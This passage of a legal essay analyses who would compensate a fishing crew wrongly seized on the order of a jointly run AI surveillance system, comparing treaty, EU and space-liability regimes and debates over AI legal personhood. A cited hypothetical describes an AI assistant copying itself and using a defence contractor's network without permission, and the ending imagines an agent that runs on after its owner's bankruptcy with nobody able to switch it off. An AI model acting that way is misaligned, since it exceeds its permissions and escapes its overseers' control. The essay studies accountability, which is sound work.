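Even so, the directive would give the crew very little. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It would not cover damage to a boat used only for fishing commercially, or earnings lost during detention unless the detention also made the fisherman ill. A mistaken order typically causes a loss of liberty and income, which the directive largely leaves out.

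A rule that copied the directive but also covered those losses would make F liable for the full 1,000,000 euros in all three versions of the case. Liability would depend on who made the model, regardless of whether a treaty body, a company or nobody in particular ran the system, and this may be the rule's greatest advantage for victims. F would also have to pay for mistakes that better-trained officers in the control room could have caught, and would presumably raise its price to cover them.

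### Partners who cannot agree who was in charge

When the drafters of the Law of the Sea Convention allowed organisations to join, they had to protect other states from confusion over who held which powers. The European Community, for example, had taken over some of its members' powers, including those over fisheries conservation, but not others. Annex IX requires an organisation that joins to declare which matters fall within its competence. Under Article 6 of that annex, any state party can also ask the organisation and its members who is responsible for a specific matter. If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they become jointly and severally liable.

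This rule makes the parties who created a muddled arrangement liable for it, and they can avoid that liability by keeping clear records. Suppose a similar rule applied in version 1 and the crew's home state, D, asked who had to check alerts before a seizure. If A replied that the body's staff did and the body replied that A's officers did, D could claim the whole 1,000,000 euros from C. After one such request, C would probably take much more interest in how the control room was organised. The crew could not make the request themselves, because only states that are parties may do so.

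The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered Article 6 in a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing off West Africa. EU members have transferred their powers over fishing agreements to the Union, so the judges said that the Union alone would be liable for breaching such an agreement. They noted that other states may ask whether the Union or its members are responsible, and that the Union and its members are jointly and severally liable if those states get no adequate answer. Allocating responsibility clearly can thus help members as well as outsiders.

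The EU's Court of Justice has given an individual a similar advantage. Slovak prosecutors were investigating the businessman Marián Kočner in connection with the 2018 murder of a journalist and his fiancée, and they asked Europol, the EU's police agency, to extract data from his phones. The Slovak press later published intimate messages from the phones. Kočner sued Europol, but a lower EU court dismissed the claim in 2021 because he had not proved that the leak came from Europol rather than the Slovak authorities.

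In *Kočner v Europol* (March 2024), the Court of Justice reversed that part of the decision. It interpreted the Europol Regulation as making the agency and the member state jointly and severally liable for unlawful data processing that occurs while they work together. A claimant has to show that such processing took place and harmed him, but not which of the two was at fault. Europol and the member state can settle their shares of responsibility afterwards, and Europol's management board decides if they disagree. Kočner had asked for 50,000 euros for the published messages, and the Court awarded him 2,000.

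The same court has since ruled on cases involving the border agency Frontex. In 2016 Greece and Frontex flew a Syrian family to Turkey, although the family had said they wanted asylum. A lower court rejected their claim in 2023, reasoning that Frontex had only provided support and that Greece decided whom to return. In December 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back, because Frontex had its own duty to check that a return decision existed for each person on the flight. On the same day, it eased the burden of proof for a man who said the authorities had pushed him back at sea, since the authorities hold most of the evidence.

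Both approaches would suit the fishing crew. Under the Europol rule, they could argue that the false match was unlawful data processing and sue B without knowing whether the mistake arose in the model, the control room or the patrol boat. The Frontex judgment suggests that a joint body might also have a duty to check what its partners send it. But both decisions concern EU agencies, which people can sue in EU courts, whereas an organisation with full immunity would never have to answer such a claim. The Europol ruling also rests on the text of one regulation.

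### When the body has too little money

Even if everyone agrees that the joint body is responsible, it still has only 200,000 euros. Pellet thought the failure to solve this problem was the least excusable weakness of the 2011 Articles. An organisation cannot levy taxes or issue money, so it can pay only with what its members give it. The International Labour Organization warned the Commission that saving for possible compensation would reduce the funds for its ordinary work, and that a duty of full reparation could even make an organisation disappear.

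Pellet answered that the members should provide the money, though he did not think they were responsible for the wrongful act itself. He reasoned that states that create a separate legal person accept that it may do wrong and have to pay, and so agree to give it the means to pay. In 2007 he proposed an article that stated this duty outright. After four years of redrafting, only the weaker Article 40 remained, under which members must do what the organisation's own rules require.

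He gave the failed launch of a nuclear-powered rocket as an example of damage that no organisation could cover. States had adopted a stronger rule for rockets decades earlier, in the 1972 Space Liability Convention. Article XXII applies the Convention to an organisation that conducts space activities if the organisation declares that it accepts the Convention and most of its members are parties to both the Convention and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The European Space Agency has made this declaration. If such an organisation is liable, its members that are parties to the Convention are jointly and severally liable with it. The claimant state must claim from the organisation first, and can turn to the members only if the organisation has not paid within six months of the parties agreeing on a sum or a claims commission setting one.

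Under a rule like this in version 1, D and the body agree that the crew lost 1,000,000 euros, and the body pays 200,000. Six months later, D sends a bill for the remaining 800,000 to whichever of A, B and C seems most likely to pay. If it chooses C, C has to recover A's and B's shares under whatever their founding treaty provides. The body keeps its independence because nobody needs to prove that a member controlled it, and the members have a reason to give it a proper budget or buy insurance.

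The Convention has been less useful in practice than its text suggests. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up and accepted 3 million in 1981. Only states can bring claims, so an injured person depends on a government being willing to bring one. A claims commission's award binds the parties only if they have agreed to be bound. Like the Product Liability Directive, the Convention covers injury, loss of life and damage to property, so it does not obviously extend to lost liberty.

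Still, governments that would not accept a general duty to top up an organisation's funds in 2011 had already accepted a much stricter duty for rockets. Perhaps this was easier because few states launched rockets and almost any state could be hit by one. Shared AI systems may also come to have few operators and potential victims everywhere, but the operators have less to gain from a strict rule if they expect the victims to live in states that can do little to help them.

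### Harm without a broken rule

None of this helps if the body broke no obligation. General international law would bind it even if it had signed no treaties, and Mohay and colleagues argued that this includes peremptory norms, which no treaty can override. But it is hard to find a general rule that forbids honest mistakes by a careful operator.

States can choose between two standards when they write such a rule. Under due diligence, which applies to sponsors of seabed mining, a party breaches its duty only if it took less care than the risk required. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. The Space Liability Convention uses strict liability for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, and a fault standard for damage in space, where everyone involved has chosen to take part.

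Suppose the surveillance system checks 10,000 boats a year and wrongly orders four seizures, each costing a crew 1,000,000 euros. If the operator tested the system properly, the crews bear the full 4,000,000 under due diligence, whereas the operator bears it under strict liability. A strictly liable operator would add a second human check that cost 1,500,000 euros a year and prevented two of the four mistakes, because it would avoid 2,000,000 in compensation. Under due diligence, a court would first have to decide whether a careful operator needed the check.

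Strict liability has drawbacks too. It can discourage useful activity, and an operator with little money may go bankrupt, so lawmakers often combine it with compulsory insurance and a cap on total liability. It also doesn't settle which decisions count as mistakes. A rocket that lands on a house has clearly done damage, but a patrol that stops an innocent boat for twenty minutes may have done nothing more than ordinary policing, and a treaty would have to define where compensation begins.

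Due diligence suits AI fairly well because the standard becomes stricter as knowledge improves. The seabed judges said measures that are careful enough at one time may later become insufficient in light of new scientific or technological knowledge, and that riskier activities require more care. An operator therefore could not rely on precautions that newer tests had shown to be inadequate. The standard is still weakest where the crew most needs it, when a well-run system makes a rare mistake that nobody can explain.

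The International Law Commission left liability for lawful activities out of both sets of Articles, but dealt with it in principles adopted in 2006. These recommend that operators of hazardous activities pay for harm without proof of fault, and that states arrange extra funds if the operator's money runs out. The principles apply only to harm that crosses a border through an activity's physical consequences, such as factory pollution, so they would be hard to apply to a mistaken order.

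### One harm and several contributors

If both the body and B acted wrongfully, Article 48 of the 2011 Articles allows D to hold each responsible for "the same internationally wrongful act". D cannot recover more than the crew lost, and a party that pays can seek contributions from the others. A claimant may also file a claim early against a party with only subsidiary responsibility, as long as the claim is conditional on the main party's failure to pay.

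Article 48 does not settle how much each party owes. One example the International Law Commission gave was a 1994 ruling by the Community's own court that the Community and its members were jointly liable for aid promises they had made together, because the agreement did not divide the obligations between them. Article 48 also applies only when the parties are responsible for "the same" act, but harm from a shared AI system will usually come from several different acts, such as a careless update followed by a careless check.

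Nollkaemper and Jacobs (2013), in *Shared Responsibility in International Law*, traced this difficulty to the way lawyers think about responsibility. Most of the rules assume that each state or organisation answers independently for its own conduct, which works badly when nobody can say how much of the harm each one caused. They gave as examples climate change, joint military operations, and border patrols that several states run with Frontex.

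An early test case concerned Nauru, which Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom administered jointly until 1968. Mining under their administration removed the phosphate from much of the island. Nauru sued only Australia at the International Court of Justice. In 1992 the court let the case go ahead without the other two states, but left open whether Australia would owe full compensation or only a share. Australia settled the following year for 107 million Australian dollars, and the other two states later contributed 12 million each.

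*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes that when the wrongful acts of several states or organisations contribute to an indivisible injury, each owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. Whichever one pays can then recover from the others. An injury is indivisible if no factual test can separate the contributions. In version 3, suppose A's agent misreads a radar image and B's agent fails to check it. Neither failure alone would have led to the seizure, so A and B would each owe the full 1,000,000 euros if both had broken an obligation. But if B's patrol also tore the crew's nets while boarding, B alone would pay for the nets.

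The Guiding Principles also require less knowledge than the 2011 Articles. Under Article 58, an assisting state must have known the circumstances of the wrongful act, but under the Guiding Principles it is enough that the state should have known them. A could therefore be responsible for supplying radar data to a system with a high error rate even if its analysts had never looked at the errors. The Guiding Principles also require each responsible party to make sure that the others stop the wrongful act. This duty would be valuable in version 3, where each party controls only its own agent.

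One objection to full reparation is that it can fall heavily on a minor contributor. If A's officers had only a one-in-ten chance of catching the mistake, A would owe 100,000 euros under the Dutch courts' approach to lost chances, but 1,000,000 under the Guiding Principles unless a tenth counts as "negligible". Much of any real dispute would be about what that word means. The International Court of Justice has been more flexible. In 2022, when it assessed what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for Uganda's part in a war with many participants, it said that one actor may sometimes have to repair all the damage, but that in other situations the actors should share the reparation.

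Readers also can't easily tell how much of the text is existing law. In an earlier version, *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2019), the same group wrote that it would "substantiate, supplement, and adjust" the rules, and promised to point out any departure from them. A few months later, Nollkaemper and colleagues called the Principles interpretive and no longer separated old rules from new. They had some reason for this, since the Commission works similarly, but a government facing a large bill would ask which rules it had ever agreed to.

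Another objection comes from Nollkaemper's own 2013 article with Jacobs, which argued that lawyers should abandon the "fiction" that a small set of principles could handle every case, whatever the actors, interests and conduct involved. The fifteen Guiding Principles apply to almost every case, but they do not cover firms as responsible parties, so they would give the crew no claim against F. The idea of shared responsibility also had doubters well before 2020, including the international lawyer Andrea Bianchi, who called a 2012 lecture on it "My Difficulties with Sharing".

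### Who would pay the crew?

The table below applies a rule modelled on each regime to the 1,000,000 euros. For versions 1 and 2, it assumes that the operator and B each broke an obligation towards the crew and that F's update made the model defective. In version 3, A's agent, which runs on F's model, misread the radar image and B's agent failed to check it, again in breach of obligations to the crew. A, B and F can all afford to pay. Results marked (H) are hypothetical because states would have to adopt or extend a rule before anyone owed the money. Unmarked results are inferences from existing law, and immunity could still prevent the crew from collecting.

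| Rule | Version 1: treaty body | Version 2: company under A's law | Version 3: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, including the 2011 Articles | The body pays 200,000. B pays for harm from its own wrongful acts, and F may owe damages under national law. | The company pays what it can. B and F are in the same position as in version 1. | A, B and F each pay for whatever harm the crew can trace to them. |
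| Seabed sponsorship | F pays first, then a fund. F's sponsoring state pays only for harm its poor supervision caused. (H) | The company and F pay first, then a fund. Their sponsoring states pay only for harm their poor supervision caused. (H) | F pays first, then a fund. A and B still answer for their own agents. (H) |
| Product Liability Directive, extended to lost income and liberty | F pays 1,000,000. (H) | F pays 1,000,000. (H) | F pays 1,000,000. (H) |
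| Law of the Sea Convention, Annex IX | A, B or C pays the whole sum if they and the body do not say who was responsible. (H) | The states that own the company pay the whole sum on the same condition. (H) | Any of the states pays the whole sum on the same condition. (H) |
| Europol rule | The crew can collect the whole sum from B without proving whose mistake it was. (H) | The crew can collect it from the company or B. (H) | The crew can collect it from A or B. (H) |
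| Space Liability Convention | The body pays 200,000. Six months later, D can claim 800,000 from A, B or C. (H) | Any state that took part in setting up the system pays 1,000,000. (H) | A or B pays 1,000,000. They then divide it by fault, or equally if fault is unclear. (H) |
| Guiding Principles | B pays 1,000,000 and can seek a share from the body. (H) | B pays 1,000,000. The company is outside the Principles. (H) | A or B pays 1,000,000 and can seek a share from the other. (H) |

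## Should a jointly controlled AI system become a legal person itself?

Under every rule in the table, the crew's money comes from a state, a company, a fund or a treaty body. Some lawyers would add an AI system that is itself a legal person and pays for its own mistakes. Writers on AI usually call legal personality "personhood". They tend to compare AI systems with companies, ships or rivers and seldom with international organisations, so most of the comparison with international organisations is inference.

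### Electronic persons and state bans

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving robots a legal status of their own, under which the most advanced might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The resolution did not bind the Commission, and the idea failed. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) attributes the failure to unclear criteria for which machines would qualify, a lack of safeguards and practical details, and industry's dislike of the legal uncertainty.

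Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made a forceful criticism of this idea in 2017, warning that people would use electronic persons to escape liability. Two of their examples were the International Tin Council, which could be held liable but had no money, and the UN, which has money but is rarely held liable for harm. They expected claimants against an electronic person to face one of these problems.

Some American states have since banned AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Tennessee's governor signed a similar bill in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, and by 20 April it had also received a "do pass" recommendation (JD Supra, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026).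 *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and attributes them mainly to religious belief, concern for child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm.

Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's does the same for weather and plants, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* explains. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reported that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill argued AI should have no more rights than a hammer. These laws probably don't prevent anyone from putting an AI system in charge of a company, because a company whose software makes every decision is still a company. This would depend on the wording in each state.

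### Usefulness and moral worth

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates two reasons for making something a legal person. The instrumental reason is that it is useful, as with companies. The inherent reason is that the thing deserves it, as human beings do. He thinks neither reason is yet sufficient for AI.

On usefulness, Chesterman argues that the comparison with companies fails because a company is made up of people, and its decisions can ultimately be traced to them, while an AI system is a manufactured thing whose behaviour even its makers may not understand. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which owns nothing. AI also does not need personhood to do business, since American law already lets software conclude contracts on a user's behalf. On moral worth, he finds no evidence that any system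 is conscious, though he would reconsider if that changed.

He would rather require traceable code, strict oversight and financial security against possible harm. He would also accept company structures for AI if any limits on liability were transparent. So he objects less to building a legal entity around an AI system than to treating the system itself as the entity.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish two kinds of legal personhood. They describe companies and similar legal persons as organisational structures that connect people who already exist. Even where lawmakers have made a river a legal person, they argue, the person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. Human beings are legal persons in another sense, because the law recognises them but does not create them. Alexander and colleagues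 expect that it will be hard to keep treating some future AI systems as objects, but they want lawyers to specify which kind of personhood they mean.

If this view of companies and rivers is right, A, B and C can create a legal person by organising themselves. A law that declared their surveillance software a legal person would also, in effect, create an arrangement among the people involved with the software, and the crew would need to know which of those people had to pay.

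### Finding someone to sue

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the most detailed case for a new kind of legal entity in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a man who asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant copies itself seventeen times and consults other companies' models, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

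Investigators in this story have to connect the act to a human being, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They also have to work out which of the shifting pieces of software count as one agent with one set of goals, which Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity. Without thick identity, a penalty might fall on software that did nothing wrong, which would not deter the software that did.

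Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners would have to disclose their names. They would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to 100 dollars. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's certificate would be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not argue that the agent had exceeded its powers. A victim would therefore have less to prove than under Article 8 of the 2011 Articles, which requires the agent to have acted in an official capacity.

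Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to behave better than unregistered agents. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. Its AI managers would therefore choose subordinates carefully and check their work, while badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. The agents would have to respond to incentives, but they wouldn't have to be conscious. But this is a prediction, and it fits a trading business better than a government system. If A's surveillance agent lost a lawsuit, A's treasury would probably refill its account, and the pressure to improve would fall on A's officials.

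Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, reject personhood and look for the responsible humans instead. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system sends out other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The victim cannot sue the agents, and the user never asked for any copying. Mukherjee and Chang would have a court examine three features of the system:

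- its goals, as evidence of what people intended;
- its predictions, as evidence of what they could have foreseen;
- its safety design, as evidence of how much care they took.

The court would then draw a graph of who influenced what, and divide the blame among the developer, any firm that adapted the model, the operator and the user. This works with existing law and needs no register, but the court has to rely on whatever records have survived. An A-corp would produce signed records as it operated. Lawmakers could require such signatures without making the system a legal person, and a court could then use the signed records to draw its graph.

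### Systems without an owner

Tracing blame to humans is hardest when no identifiable human remains. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the system then harmed someone, a rule requiring every system to have a responsible owner would not help the victim. Owners can also hide behind anonymous companies or argue that they could not have foreseen what their system would do.

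Leibo and colleagues propose that some AI systems should have to register as legal persons. A court could then seize a system's money or cancel its registration. They see a precedent in maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or unknown, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so a system could face penalties without having, for example, a right to vote.

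Alexander and colleagues dispute that ships are a precedent for AI personhood. They say an action against a ship gives the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, but does not make the ship a person. When the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828, nobody held the wine itself responsible. A legislature could therefore let courts seize an ownerless system's money and shut down its servers without declaring it a person. This objection might not trouble Leibo and colleagues, who judge a label by its usefulness rather than its truth.

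A ship also has an advantage over software because it is usually worth something and cannot be copied. To make sure there is money to seize, Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring the system to hold registered capital or insurance, which they call a "digital *peculium*" after the fund a Roman master could give a slave to trade with. Copying is a harder problem, because a penalised system could clone itself and register under a new name, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. Leibo and colleagues' remedies include tying each identity to a human operator where there is one, and having the few companies that supply the underlying models refuse service to penalised agents.

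### Using the companies that exist

Brensing thinks existing company law is enough and proposes a pair of companies. An AI system runs the day-to-day business of an operating company, which can own property and make contracts. A holding company controlled by a human owns the operating company, can veto its decisions or shut it down, and bears ultimate liability. The operating company's articles limit its purposes and forbid, for example, any work on weapons. A trial version is under development in Cyprus.

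Brensing responds to the objection that this would hide the people responsible by arguing that they are already hard to find, because blame spreads among developers, operators and data suppliers. The operating company he proposes would at least give victims a known defendant. A court could hold the humans directly liable if they had set up the structure to avoid their obligations.

The weak point is the holding company. It would also be a limited company, so its promise of ultimate liability would be worth only what it owns, unless a court agreed to reach beyond its assets. Half the operating company's net profit would also go to research, legal work and advocacy, including advocacy for the recognition of artificial entities. If it made 400,000 euros a year, 200,000 would leave the company annually, which could leave too little to pay a crew owed 1,000,000 euros. A joint venture using this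 model would need a large reserve or insurance policy before it paid for anything else.

Version 2 of the fishing-boat case already resembles his model, because the company's owners can outvote or replace its managers. The crew can sue the company, so nobody has to settle whether the software is a person.

### Who could grant personality under international law

All these proposals concern national law. *The Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality* (Talimonchik, 2021) is unusual in asking whether an AI system could become a person under international law. It concludes that only states could make it one, through a treaty or custom, meaning a consistent practice that states accept as law.

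She describes two routes. States might give AI systems the status of companies in their own civil law, and a custom might develop from that. Or they might reach a consensus at international organisations, record it in a UN or UNESCO document and then write it into national law. She would consider either route only for autonomous general AI, which she said in 2021 did not exist. AI systems have since become much more independent, but Brensing found that the main international frameworks, including UNESCO's, still treat them as tools under human control.

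Talimonchik also doubts that ordinary companies are international persons. In her view, they merely benefit from rules that states have made, as when a company complains to the European Court of Human Rights. If she is right, an AI system with a company's status would have no international duties of its own, so the crew could not accuse it of breaching international law.

International organisations did not need a general custom to gain legal personality, but the UN had fifty founding states when the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that non-members must accept its personality. If A alone registered its surveillance agent as a person, D would have no comparable reason to accept that the agent, rather than A, owed the crew money. Chesterman thinks other states would probably recognise such a status once one state had granted it. The American bans suggest that some governments would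 refuse, and he lists an international charter among possible ways to keep national rules from diverging.

### Do the grounds for organisations' personality carry over?

The judges in 1949 did not write a checklist, but their opinion and later cases relied on a few facts about organisations:

- The founders were themselves legal persons and could create rights and duties for one another.
- A founding text fixed the organisation's purposes, which also limited its powers.
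- The organisation had organs, through which the members could together instruct its officials.
- Its work required things that the members could not practically do by acting jointly, such as agreeing on every claim.

In version 1, the treaty body easily meets the first three conditions. Its case on the last is weaker, because three foreign ministries can agree on a letter far more easily than fifty-eight can. Small organisations have still been recognised as legal persons, so this weakness would probably not matter here.

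These facts are true of the body but not of its software, which F wrote and the body bought. F can change the software's objective in an update without a vote in any of the three states, and the software has no council in which C could object. If the founders declared the software a separate person, they would only add a second debtor, and the body could tell the crew to seek payment from the software instead.

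In version 2, the company likewise has founders, articles of association and a board. Registration under A's law makes it a legal person, so a judge does not have to infer its personality from its tasks, as one did for the UN. The case for making its software a separate person is no stronger than in version 1.

In version 3, where A, B and F run separate agents, almost nothing carries over. The three owners are legal persons, but they have founded nothing together. Each agent follows instructions that its owner can change overnight and need not show to anyone. A cannot instruct B's agent. Together, the agents produce the order to seize the boat, which none of them would have produced alone, but nobody gave them that function.

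Seyersted's theory, which relies on the facts rather than the founders' intentions, does not help much either, because three agents exchanging messages have no organ that decides for the group. But if their owners let one agent assign the tasks, settle disagreements and issue all the orders, that agent would begin to resemble a secretariat, and D's lawyers could argue that A and B had created a joint body without meaning to.

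They might prefer not to. If D proved that A and B had accidentally created such a body, it would also have shown that the body was separate from them, and the body would own nothing. The claim against Lido's investors points to a better argument for the crew, that A and B were partners, because A and B have money to pay a claim.

### Suing and paying

The 1949 opinion decided that the UN could bring claims, but not whether anyone could make it pay. International organisations could sue long before the people they harmed had much chance of getting compensation.

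Lawmakers who make AI systems legal persons could repeat this sequence. A legal person that can own property and sue in its own name is convenient for its founders from the first day, but its victims find out whether it can pay only after something goes wrong. An AI system with a full right to sue might even sue the crew, for instance if their nets damaged a drone.

The European Parliament's idea started instead with a duty to compensate for damage. If personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, a legislature could impose that duty and little else. The system would have to hold insurance or a deposit to compensate people it harmed, but it would have no general right to sue. If the insurer paid the crew and F's faulty update was to blame, the insurer could seek to recover the money from F, as insurers ordinarily do when someone else is at fault.

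At that point the system may no longer need to be a person. Cars are not legal persons, but they have number plates, registered keepers and compulsory insurance, and in many countries someone hit by a car can claim directly from its insurer.

### One defendant with insured assets

The best reason to create a legal person for version 3 is that the crew would have one defendant with money. At present they might have to sue A in A's courts, B in B's and F wherever it is based, and prove in each place what that party's agent did wrong. If each case cost them 150,000 euros in unrecoverable expenses, they would spend 450,000 to win 1,000,000. Against a single insured entity they would spend 150,000, and would only have to show that the agents had caused the seizure and that the law required compensation. A, B and F could settle their shares afterwards, with access to all the logs.

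This reverses the reasoning of 1949, when the judges wanted to spare the claimant organisation from having to assemble its members. In version 3, the victims would have to face several governments and firms at once, so they need a single body to deal with.

A-corps would not give the crew a single defendant unless the owners cooperated. If A, B and F each registered their own, the certificates would show whose agent had done what. That would be an improvement, but the crew would still face three defendants. A's A-corp could argue that B's should have caught the mistake, and B's could argue that it had relied on A's. To create a single defendant, all three owners would have to put their agents under a common entity and agree who controlled its key. That would turn version 3 into version 2, and personhood would only give legal form to an agreement the owners had to reach themselves.

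A state could require the agreement by refusing to let foreign agents work with its own unless they joined an insured entity, and a marketplace could impose the same condition on its users. But either could just as well require the owners to buy a joint insurance policy that lets victims claim directly from the insurer. Supporters of personhood can reply that an insurer has to know what it is insuring, and that agents which copy and merge are harder to describe in a policy than a car is. Some stable identity is necessary, but a register of agents and signing keys would supply it, with or without legal personality.

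Leibo and colleagues suggest another approach to groups of agents, which they call "relational": no agent could operate unless another party had accepted a duty to monitor it. If an agent caused harm, those responsible for monitoring it would also be penalised, but less severely. In version 3, B could then not dismiss the mistake as A's, because B's agent was supposed to check the alert. The crew would still need a rule for turning these penalties into compensation.

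### A shield with nothing behind it

Personhood could also leave the crew worse off than they are now. B's agent failed to check the alert, and B is a state with money. If the agent became a separate person with 200,000 euros, B could reply that the failure was not its act. The crew might then collect 200,000 euros and spend years trying to prove that B had directed the agent. A and F could do the same with their agents. In version 1 the members of a treaty body already have this protection, and personhood would extend it to parties that had not founded any organisation.

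Arbel and colleagues answer that owners with limited liability would still lose whatever they had put into the A-corp, and that a court could reach their other property if they had abused the corporate form or could reasonably have prevented the harm. If this proved too weak, lawmakers could make the owners' liability unlimited. However, courts seldom set aside a company's separate personality, and English judges refused to do the same for the Tin Council when its creditors sued the member states. A crew that had to rely on this exception would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

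Compulsory capital is a better answer, but the amount matters. If the system wrongly orders four seizures a year, each costing a crew 1,000,000 euros, a fund of 2,000,000 euros would be empty after two, and the other two crews would get nothing unless the owners had to refill it. Insurance would work better, although the insurer would also limit its payouts, and would raise the price or cancel the policy if the mistakes continued. A higher price or a cancelled policy could push the owners to repair the system faster than a court would.

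The most reliable answer is to leave the owners liable for whatever the entity cannot pay. The Space Liability Convention's rule would do this for A and B, but it covers only states, so F would need an equivalent obligation. Owner liability would also remove much of the entity's appeal to its owners, because limited liability is the incentive Arbel and colleagues rely on for voluntary adoption of A-corps, and even they doubt that voluntary adoption will be enough.

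Mukherjee and Chang's method avoids the shield. In version 3 a court might find that F had trained the model to catch as many smugglers as possible, that A had fed it radar data it knew to be poor, and that B had allowed its agent to skip a check when traffic was heavy. If the court split the blame 50, 20 and 30 per cent, F would owe 500,000 euros, A 200,000 and B 300,000. But if F went bankrupt, the crew would lose half their compensation unless the law also made A and B liable for F's share. The crew would still need a court willing to hear their case against A and B.

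F's bankruptcy is the one event in version 3 that resembles the ownerless ship. If F's agent kept running on servers F had paid for in advance and kept sending alerts to the others, A and B could ignore it, but neither could switch it off. A court would need the power to order the hosting company to shut the agent down and to seize any money left in its account. It could use that power over the agent as property, and the crew would recover only what the account contained.
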